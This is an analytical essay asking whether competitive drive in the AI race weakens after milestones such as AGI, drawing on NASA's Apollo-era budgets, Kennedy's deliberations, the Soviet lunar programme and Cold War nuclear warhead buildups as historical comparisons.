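# Does Competitive Drive in AI Development Decline After Milestones?

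## What counts as a milestone, and how competitive drive is measured

A technology race is a contest in which companies or states try to reach the same technical goal before their rivals do. The best-known examples are the Cold War races between the United States and the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons and spaceflight. Since the mid-2010s, researchers, officials and executives have also described artificial intelligence as a race, usually between American and Chinese competitors trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Earlier races give mixed evidence on whether rivals ease off once one of them reaches the goal, and for AI the question is open.

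Competitive drive matters because haste can make AI development less safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that striving to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom on safety practices and on the rules that govern them. Two of the three had already described the mechanism in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Racing makes speed a priority, and fast development leaves less room for caution and less time for society to adapt. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes the extreme case, in which competing companies cut their investment in responsible development so far that winning is worth almost nothing to the winner.

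If competitive drive falls by itself once somebody reaches the goal, dangerous haste is temporary, and the problem is getting through the last stretch safely. If it does not, restraint needs another cause, such as a treaty, a law, a shortage of money or a bad scare. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned expert papers, opens by predicting that the US–China race will probably intensify as AGI comes nearer. That forecast does not cover what happens after AGI arrives.

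### Contestants, races and goals

Competitive drive is how hard a contestant tries to get or stay ahead, which shows in its spending, speed and acceptance of risk. The leader is the contestant ahead at a given moment, and the follower is the one behind. In AI it can be hard to tell who is leading. *AI and Arms Races*, from CEPA, a think tank on European security, asks how anyone would measure this, and Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* reported in July 2025 that good measures for ranking any two models were lacking. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so an unchanged model can lose that status when more capable ones appear.

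A milestone is a goal whose achievement contestants and observers can recognise, such as a Moon landing or a first nuclear test. A finish line is a milestone after which further effort brings a contestant little or no benefit. Most milestones are not finish lines. For example, a team that gets a new rocket engine to fire for the first time has reached a milestone but still has work to do.

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the atomic bomb as their model of a milestone. It was observable, since an explosion leaves no doubt that the project has succeeded, and it had an immediate impact. They deny that AGI would have either property. Observability alone is enough to make something a milestone here, but impact affects what happens next. An achievement that everyone sees but that changes nobody's position gives rivals no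 material reason to slow down or speed up, though it may still affect their morale.

How a milestone affects drive also depends on what the contestants want. *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* (Barnhart, 2022) defines an international race as one in which two or more states base large improvements in their capabilities on the past, present and expected improvements of others. In an arms race, the military version, each side builds power in response to the other, so relative strength matters and parity may be enough to feel safe. In a prestige race, the main reward is being seen to achieve something first.

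Barnhart infers from this difference that a feat must be public to earn prestige, whereas a weapon can protect its owner even if it is kept secret. The feat must also be exclusive, dramatic and easy for non-experts to understand. Coming second earns little prestige, and a high-ranking state that repeats a lesser rival's achievement may even look like a latecomer. Prestige races should therefore have finish lines more often than arms races do, at least for a particular feat, since the loser can still seek prestige through a different kind of achievement.

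Companies fit neither description neatly. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* applies an economist's definition to them, in which a technological race is a competition where the largest reward goes to the first company to develop the technology. Under this definition, companies that finish later can still receive sizeable rewards, and the size of those rewards determines whether a beaten company has any reason to continue.

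AGI is an awkward goal for any of these races because its definitions set different requirements. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which calls AGI a "critical milestone", traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rendall and his co-authors set the bar at the most competent humans across most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists a definition common in expert surveys, called high-level machine intelligence, which requires only the level of a typical human in most professions. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult as its standard and measures it with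 adapted human psychological tests, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

A company could meet one of these thresholds years before it meets another, so "after AGI" has no single date. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that whoever sets the working definition also determines when somebody can announce that AGI has arrived, and that this timing can affect company valuations and trigger or delay regulation.

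Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice, and that it could follow AGI quickly. For anyone who believes this, AGI is a step towards a larger prize.

### Milestones that end a contest and milestones that extend it

Some milestones end a contest because whoever gets there first takes the reward and nothing comparable is left to win. Others start a new stage of competition, because they prove to rivals that the goal is achievable or give the leader a tool or threat that rivals feel they must answer. A milestone can also do both. The atomic bomb completed a wartime project begun against Germany and set off a contest with the Soviet Union.

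People recognise some milestones only afterwards. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time" and expected people to disagree even about the year it arrived. Such a milestone may still have ended a contest or opened a new stage, but it can't lead anyone to relax until they notice it. A mistaken announcement of a milestone could change behaviour at once if investors and rivals believed it.

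*Against racing to AGI* disputes the view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. If that view is right, reaching a milestone reduces competitive drive only when it changes the payoffs, for instance by leaving nothing more to win or by putting the leader too far ahead to catch.

### Measuring drive

Competitive drive can only be measured indirectly. In April 1961 President Kennedy asked whether the United States was making its maximum effort in space and whether people were working on the existing programmes 24 hours a day. His vice-president, Johnson (1961), replied with several kinds of evidence in *Evaluation of Space Program*. He estimated that going faster would cost about $500 million more in the 1962 fiscal year, and an average of about $1 billion a year above existing estimates over ten years. He also reported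 shifts and hours, including an average 54-hour week at the contractor for Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space. He concluded that the country was "neither making maximum effort" nor getting the results needed for leadership.

Wernher von Braun, the rocket engineer, wrote to Johnson the next day and raised the issue of risk. He thought an American crew of three could fly around the Moon in 1965 or 1966, while the Soviets might send one man around it in 1962 or 1963 if they were willing to waive certain emergency safety features. Part of that three-year gap came from the larger rocket the Soviets already had, but he plainly thought the waiver would also save time. He also warned against giving too much weight to long hours, because tired engineers make mistakes, and advised against a third shift in research and development.

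Absolute spending is the most obvious measure of competitive drive, and the one most likely to worry a rival, since it determines how many rockets or data centres a programme can buy. Its growth rate is often more informative. Defence analyst Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Texas National Security Review, 2021) applies a test that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under this test, military spending normally grows by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 to 25%, in two or more countries at once and because of their rivalry.

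Scharre could not calculate a growth rate for military AI spending, so he used its share of the defence budget instead. American defence spending on AI research was an estimated $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget, which he judged far too little for an arms race. In a later interview with Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1%. Both figures leave out private companies, which account for most AI investment, so they provide evidence about military competition but little evidence about competition to build frontier models.

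Budget share measures priority, meaning how much a government or company gives up elsewhere to compete. By Barnhart's figures, the United States devoted over 4% of its federal budget to space and technology at the height of the space race; defence took 43.3% in 1965. But a share can also change because the total budget changes for unrelated reasons. As a hypothetical example, a state reaches a milestone in year one, and we compare its programme five years later, after prices have risen by 30%.

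| | Year 1 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the programme | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| Whole state budget | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Programme's share of the budget | 4% | 2.5% |
| Programme spending in year-1 prices | $4 billion | about $3.8 billion |

Spending has risen by a quarter, its share of the budget has fallen by more than a third, and the programme can buy slightly less than before. A newspaper could truthfully report any of the three. If prices had stayed flat, the programme could buy a quarter more than in year one, but its share would still have fallen. A contestant can therefore do more every year while its share falls, because the rest of the budget is growing faster.

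The number of competitors is easy to count but can mislead, because three companies may drop out while the two that remain double their budgets. Speed, measured for example by the interval between one frontier model and the next, can fall because developers have stopped hurrying or because the next step is harder. Acceptance of risk probably matters most for safety, but it is the least well documented, since few organisations disclose which tests they skipped.

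Investigations sometimes reveal how much testing developers skipped. Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft whose developers, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the haste came from the budget schedule rather than a rival. Skipped tests are good evidence of haste, but showing that competition caused it requires further evidence.

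### Telling a milestone's effect from other causes

A contestant's spending may fall after it reaches its goal because it succeeded, because its rival gave up, because the next step costs more than anyone will pay, because a war or recession diverted the money, or because a new government has different plans. Several of these can happen in the same year.

The possible causes of a cutback leave somewhat different evidence. If a rival's withdrawal is the cause, the cuts should follow news of the withdrawal, whether or not the contestant has met its own goal. If the cause is general austerity, programmes that have reached no milestone should be cut too. The case for success as the cause is strongest when the leader cuts back while its total budget is growing, the same people remain in office and the rival is still trying. These conditions seldom occur together, and there have been few major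 technology races to compare.

The timing of a decline in spending is a firmer test. If spending peaks in year five and the goal is reached in year eight, reaching the goal cannot have caused the three years of decline before it. Confidence of success may have contributed, since managers who expect to meet the goal on time stop asking for more money. The decline may also reflect the normal course of a large engineering project, in which spending is often highest while factories and test stands are being built and lower afterward.

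Contracts can keep a government spending for years after it has lost interest, so steady spending just after a milestone is weak evidence that drive has lasted. New orders and plans for a follow-on project respond sooner to a loss of interest.

Competitive drive is also harder to measure in a fast-growing industry like AI, because a milestone could weaken it without causing spending to fall. Spending that would otherwise have doubled might rise by only half. Detecting this requires an estimate of what competitors would have spent if nobody had reached the milestone. Leaders and followers also need to be measured separately, because total effort can stay the same when a leader relaxes and a follower works harder.

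### Four views

One view is that competitive drive falls once the goal is met. According to Axios, this happened after Apollo, when both superpowers retreated from human space exploration. A second view is that each success starts another round, as when decades of nuclear competition followed the first atomic bomb. A third, from an article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, is that "the race metaphor implies a finish line, but AI competition has none". Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions a fourth view, that the first to reach AGI wins a permanent, decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

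## The view that drive falls once the goal is met, and the space race behind it

The argument that drive falls after success is strongest for prestige races. Only one country could be the first to land people on the Moon, so once the United States had done it, no later flight could win that prize. Further landings would still cost a great deal but impress fewer people. Voters who had accepted the cost in order to beat the Soviet Union would question further spending, and presidents who had wanted the victory would already have it.

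An organisation built around a single goal also has trouble after reaching it. NASA's *After Apollo, What Next?*, a chapter of the agency's own history, lists Apollo's apparent devotion to one objective among the things that hurt the programme, along with its cost and the competing demands of war and welfare. Arms Control Wonk's *The Moon Race* (2012) quotes the historian John Logsdon as saying that "Apollo turned out to be a dead-end undertaking". The shuttle and the space station that followed Apollo never left low Earth orbit.

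Axios recalled this retreat in its coverage of the AI race. Historians of spaceflight have studied it in far more detail, but as American politics, and they make no claim about AI. The analogy applies to AI only if most of the value of reaching AGI comes from reaching it first. NASA earned no revenue from landing on the Moon, whereas a company with a very capable model can sell access to it.

### What Kennedy was paying for

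Kennedy's view of the lunar goal, which he set in May 1961, largely fits the argument. On 21 November 1962 he met James Webb, NASA's administrator, and other space and budget officials to discuss whether Apollo should get about $400 million extra. Brainerd Holmes, who ran manned spaceflight, believed the money could bring the landing forward from October 1967 to May. Webb doubted that it would save much time. Kennedy asked him whether the landing was NASA's top priority, and Webb said it was one of several.

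Kennedy disagreed, and Day's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, made from the president's own tape, records his reasons. He said the programme was "whether we like it or not, in a sense a race", and that reaching the Moon second would be "like being second any time". He told Webb that he was "not that interested in space" and would have spread the spending over five or ten years if knowledge had been the aim. But he said the Soviet Union had made space "a test of the system".

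Kennedy was funding a race to land first on the Moon, but Webb kept proposing a different goal, "preeminence in space". He warned that he would lose support in industry and the universities if everything else had to give way to the landing. The race would end with the first landing, but a country has to keep earning preeminence for as long as it has rivals.

Kennedy did not know whether the Soviet Union was also trying to land on the Moon. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* notes that nobody had solid evidence of a Soviet lunar programme in late 1962, and that Moscow had not in fact committed itself to a landing. Kennedy was also open to cooperation. Ten days after announcing the goal, he suggested a joint mission to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest. He tried again in public at the United Nations on 20 September 1963, and Smith (1963) reported that day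 in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* that the Soviet delegates seemed delighted.

Two days before the speech, Kennedy had sounded close to giving up on Apollo's political value. He told Webb that "putting a man on the Moon really is a stunt", that space had "lost a lot of its glamour", and that the programme needed a military justification to survive. When it released the tape, the JFK Library (2011) remarked on how much his tone differed from his public optimism.

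Historians disagree about the episode. According to NASA's analysis, Kennedy was quietly looking for a way out of his commitment almost from the start. Logsdon, who listened to the whole recording for The Space Review's *Analyzing the new Kennedy tape* (2011), concluded that Kennedy was looking for a way to protect the programme from its critics. Logsdon's reading fits the end of the conversation better, since Kennedy closed by saying "We've got to hold this thing." On either reading, the president who had started the race was willing to share the Moon landing six years before it happened.

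Congress was less willing to cooperate. Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on manned spaceflight, told his staff he would just as soon cooperate with a rattlesnake. Around the same time, a House appropriations subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's requested budget from $5.7 billion to $4.2 billion. The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* recounts how Alton Frye, then a young analyst at RAND, noticed that Kennedy may have weakened his own case for the money by talking of cooperation. Kennedy's murder in November ended the plan and turned Apollo into a memorial that few politicians cared to attack.

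### NASA's budget from 1959 to 1975

NASA opened in October 1958, so its first budget year was fiscal 1959. US fiscal years in this period began on 1 July of the previous calendar year. The Planetary Society's *Historical NASA Budget Dataset* records the agency's funding from fiscal 1959 on and adjusts it for inflation with an index that NASA designed for aerospace projects.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation, $ billion at the time | Appropriation, $ billion in 2025 prices | Share of federal spending |
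|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 0.33 | 5.5 | 0.16% |
| 1960 | 0.52 | 8.3 | 0.43% |
| 1961 | 0.96 | 14.9 | 0.76% |
| 1962 | 1.83 | 27.1 | 1.18% |
| 1963 | 3.67 | 52.8 | 2.29% |
| 1964 | 5.10 | 70.1 | 3.52% |
| 1965 | 5.25 | 69.8 | 4.31% |
| 1966 | 5.18 | 64.9 | 4.41% |
| 1967 | 4.97 | 59.4 | 3.45% |
| 1968 | 4.59 | 52.0 | 2.65% |
| 1969 | 4.00 | 42.9 | 2.31% |
| 1970 | 3.75 | 37.6 | 1.92% |
| 1971 | 3.31 | 31.3 | 1.61% |
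| 1972 | 3.31 | 29.6 | 1.48% |
| 1973 | 3.41 | 28.8 | 1.35% |
| 1974 | 3.04 | 24.0 | 1.21% |
| 1975 | 3.23 | 23.0 | 0.98% |

NASA's budget peaked in fiscal 1964 in inflation-adjusted dollars, in 1965 in unadjusted dollars, and in 1966 as a share of federal spending. The Council on Foreign Relations backgrounder *Space Exploration and U.S. Competitiveness* gives the same dates and roughly the same figures for the share, almost 4.5% in 1966 and 1% by 1975. Popular accounts that also put the inflation-adjusted peak in 1966 are two years late. The share probably peaked last because it appears to count money paid out, which lags behind what Congress approves.

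Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon on 20 July 1969, three weeks after fiscal 1969 ended. By then NASA's share of federal spending had been falling for about three years, and its constant-dollar budget was down 39% from its peak. That drop makes up 58% of the whole decline between 1964 and 1975. The landing cannot have caused any of that drop, although confidence that the landing was coming might have.

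### Why the money fell before the landing

Part of the fall in funding can be explained without a loss of drive, because NASA could stop paying for launch pads and test stands once it had them. *Project Apollo 1960*, by Casey Dreier, who tracks space policy at The Planetary Society, puts Apollo's total cost at $25.8 billion in the money of the time, including $5.2 billion for facilities, tracking and overhead. *Moonport*, a NASA history of the launch sites, reports that Apollo's research and development funding fell from $2.9 billion in fiscal 1967 to $2 billion in fiscal 1969, as NASA went from designing its Moon rocket, the Saturn V, to flying it.

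NASA meanwhile became more willing to take risks. George Mueller, who replaced Holmes in 1963, calculated that at the existing pace the first landing might not come until 1971. He responded by cutting test flights rather than spending more money. He planned three uncrewed Saturn V launches instead of the six in the old schedule, and NASA flew only two. The third Saturn V launch, in December 1968, carried three astronauts around the Moon. NASA was speeding up during this period, though its appropriations alone would have suggested that it was slowing down.

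NASA had plans to follow Apollo, above all Apollo Applications, a programme of further missions using Apollo's rockets and spacecraft, but the money went to other parts of the federal budget. The end of construction therefore does not explain why nothing took Apollo's place. *Apollo Applications*, the chapter on that programme in another NASA history, dates the trouble to 1965, when American troop commitments in Vietnam rose from 23,000 to 184,000. That summer President Johnson also said he would hold the federal budget to $100 billion while paying for Medicare and the War on Poverty.

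The effects showed within months. In February 1966, *Budgetary restraints* in Physics Today reported that pressure from an expected $60 billion defence budget had led NASA to cancel a solar observatory and delay Voyager, an uncrewed mission to Mars, by another two years. Apollo stayed on schedule. NASA asked for $5.58 billion for fiscal 1967, which Johnson cut to $5.012 billion and Congress to $4.968 billion, but the cuts barely affected Apollo, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history of the spacecraft. The following year, Congress cut $517 million from a $5.1 billion request, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*.

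These cuts look like an effort to save money rather than a response to having met the goal. They fell hardest on projects that had not reached any milestone, such as Voyager and the nuclear rocket engine Nerva, neither of which had flown. Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline* finds that the fall in federal research spending since 1964, as a share of the economy, came mostly from space and defence, with no dramatic drop elsewhere. Politicians who needed savings often chose to cut space.

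Johnson protected the landing itself. In early 1966 his budget director, Charles Schultze, recommended delaying it until the 1970s and canceling the projects planned to follow it. Johnson refused to make the cuts then. Schultze tried again in 1967, according to The Space Review, arguing that NASA would probably miss the deadline anyway and should abandon it, but Johnson kept the goal. In August 1968, however, almost a year before the first landing, NASA decided to end production of its Moon rocket, the Saturn V, after the fifteen already on order.

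Public opinion gave politicians little reason to resist. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, collected polls from the period. In 1964, only 26% of respondents wanted the country to "go all out" to beat the Russians to the Moon, and 66% thought it was not too important. In 1965, 4% named reaching the Moon before Russia among their top three priorities for the government. In most polls that asked whether the programme was worth its cost, more people said no than yes, although some questions mentioned $4 billion a year, which probably led some people to say no.

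The historian Roger Launius has spent years correcting the belief that Americans loved Apollo at the time and lost interest later. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) compares polling data with the anecdotes behind that belief. According to *The Myth of America's Love Affair with the Moon*, an article that quotes him, support for lunar exploration rose above half in October 1965, and a majority thought Apollo worth its cost only around the time of the landing. This evidence doesn't fit the view that voters gladly paid for Apollo until the race was won, because most of them never cared much about winning. The drive came from a few leaders, who could more easily redirect it when they had a war to pay for.

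Doubts about whether the Soviet Union was still competing are harder to weigh. In October 1963 Khrushchev announced that his country had no current plans to send cosmonauts to the Moon, wished the Americans success and promised to learn from their experience, according to a news report of the time, *Khrushchev no plans to put Soviet astronaut on moon*. Arms Control Wonk's essay compares Apollo to the wartime race for the atomic bomb against Germany, which had failed to compete. But the timing of the cuts does not fit Khrushchev's announcement. House committees were already preparing to cut the budget in the two months before it, and appropriations stayed above $5 billion for three fiscal years afterwards.

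*Chariots for Apollo* offers an explanation closer to the view that success weakens drive. It suggests that by 1966 the flights of the Saturn I rocket and of Gemini, the two-man programme before Apollo, had persuaded many Americans that they had already won. On this account, drive falls when a contestant feels sure of victory, which can happen years before the finish. But this confidence grew in the same two years as the war in Vietnam, so the budget figures cannot separate their effects. The documents of the time mostly mention the war and the new social programmes. Confidence about the race probably influenced which programme was cut to fund them.

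### What the landing changed

In constant prices, NASA's budget fell by about 9% a year between fiscal 1964 and 1969, and by about 10% a year between 1969 and 1975. If the moon landing had sharply reduced drive, the decline should have steepened more after 1969.

The government did change what it was willing to cut, though the totals don't show it. Until July 1969, presidents and Congress cut funding for almost everything around Apollo but spared the landing. Afterwards, they and NASA cut landings too. NASA cancelled Apollo 20 in January 1970, partly to free its Saturn V for Skylab, the space station that had grown out of Apollo Applications. That September it cancelled two more missions, even though it had already built the rockets. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972.

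These cancellations are the best evidence that reaching the goal mattered. Johnson had refused to postpone the first landing during a war, and nobody of similar rank fought as hard for a seventh or eighth. But other events may also have contributed to the cancellations. Richard Nixon had replaced Johnson six months before Apollo 11, and the explosion that nearly killed the crew of Apollo 13 in April 1970 came between the two rounds of cancellations. Each further flight risked a public disaster for the sake of science, which had never been the main reason for going.

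The larger effect may have been that new projects did not begin. NASA wanted a permanent space station, lunar bases and a human expedition to Mars, but the government approved only a scaled-back shuttle. At the time of the landing, when enthusiasm for space was near its peak, Gallup found that 39% of Americans favoured an attempt to reach Mars and 53% opposed it. In a Harris survey nine months later, 56% said that going to the Moon had not been worth $4 billion a year for nine years. Winning the race did not create demand for another, and there was no prospect of a Soviet expedition to Mars that might have created it.

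Reaching a milestone short of the final goal could instead increase drive. *Years of Uncertainty, 1967-1969* describes how Apollo Applications reached its low point in late summer 1968, when its most ambitious project was under threat of cancellation. Apollo 8's successful flight around the Moon that Christmas revived the programme's prospects. The flight showed that the hardware worked, and the Moon landing was still to come.

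### The losing side

The Soviet Union entered the Moon race late. It began building facilities for a giant rocket, the N1, in the spring of 1963 without a clear plan for using it, and approved a landing programme only on 3 August 1964. Sergei Korolev, its chief rocket designer, told Khrushchev that the programme would cost about $4 billion, less than a sixth of Apollo's final cost. One of Korolev's engineers told the historian Asif Siddiqi that Korolev may have made this request because of a Saturn launch in May 1964, which carried the first dummy Apollo capsule. The claim that America's opponent failed to compete is therefore too strong, because the Soviet Union did compete, though in secret, three years behind and with far less money.

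The N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972, never with a crew, and failed every time. The second attempt, less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed, destroyed its launch pad. The last two launches took place after the Americans had won, so losing the race did not stop the programme at once. The leadership suspended it only in 1974. By then the repeated failures would have been reason enough to end it, and so would the lost race.

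Soviet planners had meanwhile turned to space stations. They launched the first, Salyut 1, in April 1971, and over the next two decades gained far more experience of long stays in orbit than the Americans did. Until 1989 they publicly denied that they had ever been racing to the Moon. This roughly fits Barnhart's account of prestige, since copying Apollo would have drawn attention to their defeat, while a station let them claim leadership in something new.

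It is unclear whether the change of direction saved money. Moscow kept its space budget secret, and outsiders had to estimate it from what they could see of rockets and factories, so Soviet spending figures are less reliable than NASA's. The Soviet Union gave up the lunar landing, but it could have kept spending as much on space as before, so its case does not show that total effort fell.

The two sides also began to cooperate. In May 1972, before the last Apollo flight, they agreed to dock an American and a Soviet spacecraft, and in July 1975 the crews met in orbit. *Moonport* treats the agreement as a clear sign of a new policy. The end of the Moon race surely made the agreement easier, because neither side had a lunar lead left to protect. But Kennedy had proposed more ambitious cooperation during the race. The agreement was also part of a wider thaw. Both governments signed limits on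 some nuclear weapons that same month, though they continued to compete in missiles.

### The return of lunar rivalry

More than half a century after Apollo 11, countries are again racing to the Moon. China intends to land astronauts there by 2030, and the United States is trying to return through Artemis, a programme that dates from a 2017 presidential directive. The United States won its race with the Soviet Union in 1969, but that did not permanently end competition to reach the Moon. China, which was not competing then, could now land astronauts before the United States returns to the surface for the first time since 1972.

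The United States is spending far less on Artemis than it did on Apollo. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, calculates that Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 prices up to its first landing, while Artemis should cost roughly $105 billion by the landing NASA plans for 2028. Apollo's funding peaked at about $42 billion a year, while Artemis has averaged about $6 billion a year. Dreier describes the pace as "a casual stroll turned into a jog". The spending gap somewhat overstates the difference in effort, because NASA can now buy launches from private companies and already owns much of the ground equipment that Apollo had to build.

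NASA's staff has shrunk despite the talk of a race. The agency's own workforce grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 by 1964. In 2025 it lost about one employee in five, and it now has around 14,000, its fewest since before Kennedy announced the lunar goal.

The White House has also asked for much less money for NASA than Congress was willing to give. Its fiscal 2026 proposal would have cut the agency's budget by 24%. After inflation, that would have been NASA's smallest budget since 1961, according to The Planetary Society's *FY2026 NASA Historical Budget with Proposed Cut Context*. Congress rejected nearly all of the cuts in January 2026 and approved $24.4 billion. In April the White House proposed another cut for fiscal 2027, this time of 23% overall. The new proposal would cut science by 47% but increase exploration, which includes Artemis, by almost 10%.

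So the administration backs its lunar ambitions with money, but it proposes to take far more from the rest of NASA than it adds for the Moon. Kennedy told Webb in November 1962 that everything except the Moon could wait, but NASA's total budget still grew by about a third in real terms in fiscal 1964, the next budget year. The 2026 appropriation is about a third of the 1964 figure in real terms and is 0.33% of federal spending.

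## The view that each milestone starts another round, and the nuclear arms race behind it

The United States could stop flying to the Moon after 1969 without endangering itself, but a state that stops building weapons while its rival continues may well be in danger. If security depends on relative strength, one side's success makes the other less safe, even when neither intends to attack. The side that is behind builds to catch up, the leader builds more as its lead shrinks, and neither reaches a point where it can safely stop.

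A guest post for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes this action and reaction as the older theory of arms races, which the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson put into equations. The pattern stems from what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which weapons that a state buys for defence can look to its rival like preparations for attack. The dilemma is worse when states know their information is poor, because they then have strong motives to guess high, according to Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, whom *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) quotes in its comparison of two historical arms races.

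If this account is right, a follower should try harder after the leader reaches a milestone, and the leader should try harder once the follower matches it. Norris describes the Cold War this way in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The Soviet Union eventually matched every American advance he lists, including the hydrogen bomb, smaller warheads, longer-range missiles and better accuracy, and each Soviet success led the United States to look for a remedy.

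### From the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, continued after Germany was out of the race. Some Americans knew before Germany surrendered in May 1945 that it was a weak competitor, although according to Arms Control Wonk this became evident only afterwards. In November 1944 an intelligence mission called Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists were nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project that winter, giving this as his reason, but almost everyone else stayed. The country was still at war with Japan and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union, so the project's leaders had other uses for the bomb and did not slow down. The first test took place in July 1945, ten weeks after the German surrender.

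After the war the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it built very few more. According to figures that the US Department of Energy declassified in 1993, it had 2 warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In early 1947 the stockpile probably held the parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. The country's effort did fall after it reached its milestone, but the low output does not prove low interest, because many scientists had gone back to universities and the reactors that made plutonium were having problems.

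The Soviet Union, by contrast, expanded the small atomic project it had run during the war. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put a special committee in charge of a much larger one. The American success had shown that the bomb worked and that only one country had it. Soviet spies supplied much of the design. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, about four years before the date the CIA had thought most likely.

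American production had already picked up by then. The United States built 43 warheads in 1948 and 123 in 1949, after tests in the spring of 1948 proved designs that got more explosive power from the same material. The Soviet blockade of Berlin, which began that June, gave the military a reason to want the weapons. Most of this first increase therefore came before the Soviet milestone.

The hydrogen bomb fits the theory better. After Truman announced the Soviet atomic test in September 1949, his officials began to argue about whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which would get most of its power from fusion and could be hundreds of times stronger than an atomic bomb. A committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer, which advised the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed a crash programme. Its members argued that a large stock of atomic bombs would deter the Soviet Union even if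 it had a hydrogen bomb, and some hoped that American restraint would set an example. The commissioners voted three to two against the bomb, but the military chiefs wanted it. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three senior advisers for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and when they said yes, he decided that he had no choice but to go ahead.

Truman was reacting to what the Soviet Union might do, since his advisers had no firm evidence of a Soviet hydrogen bomb project. In fact, Soviet physicists had studied the idea for several years, and Andrei Sakharov had joined a design group in 1948. Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, Truman's decision did not cause the Soviet bomb, and the two countries were pursuing the same weapon, each expecting the other to build it, more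 than they were responding to each other's moves.

The United States exploded its first thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952, a refrigerated installation too heavy for any aircraft to carry. The Soviet Union tested a smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb on 22 November 1955. It had taken four years to match the American atomic bomb and three to match the hydrogen bomb. In August 1957 it took the lead with the first long flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM).

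### Warhead counts from 1945 to 2026

Warhead numbers show how far the two sides went. The American figures in the table up to 1967 are official, and the peak of 31,255 appears in the US Department of Defense's *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010). The Soviet figures are outside estimates. Those up to 1967 come from *GLOBAL NUCLEAR STOCKPILES, 1945-2009*, published by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition. The American and Soviet figures for 1986 both come from Human Progress. The 2026 figures are estimates by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a page that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date.

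| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 8,339 |
| 1986 | 23,317 | 40,159 |
| 2026 | about 3,700 | about 4,400 |

The 2026 figures leave out retired warheads that are waiting for dismantlement, which would bring the totals to about 5,042 and 5,420.

The Soviet numbers are estimates and are less exact than they look. Scholars also had to estimate the American count until the government released it. An older table by Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, lists 110 American weapons for 1948, more than double the official 50. Estimates for the Soviet Union, which was far more secretive, could be at least as wrong. For the world peak in 1986, Human Progress gives 64,449 warheads and Kristensen and colleagues give about 70,300, and the gap probably comes mostly from the Soviet count.

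Even if the table's figures contain large errors, they don't fit well with a pure theory of action and reaction. Between 1955 and 1967 the United States added almost 29,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 8,000. The United States already had twelve times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1955, yet it added them more than three times as fast. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, explains some of the growth before 1955 but little of the growth afterward.

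Norris attributes the buildup partly to competition among the American Army, Navy and Air Force for nuclear missions, which was a main reason the country developed so many kinds of missile. In 1956 and 1957 General James Gavin told a congressional committee that the Army alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, 106,000 of them for the battlefield. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Norris also blames a definition of deterrence loose enough to justify any number of weapons. He regards the numbers as arbitrary, whether large or small, because nobody knew how many weapons it took to deter Moscow. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found the same vagueness about AI in Washington, where nobody could say how large a lead over China would be enough.

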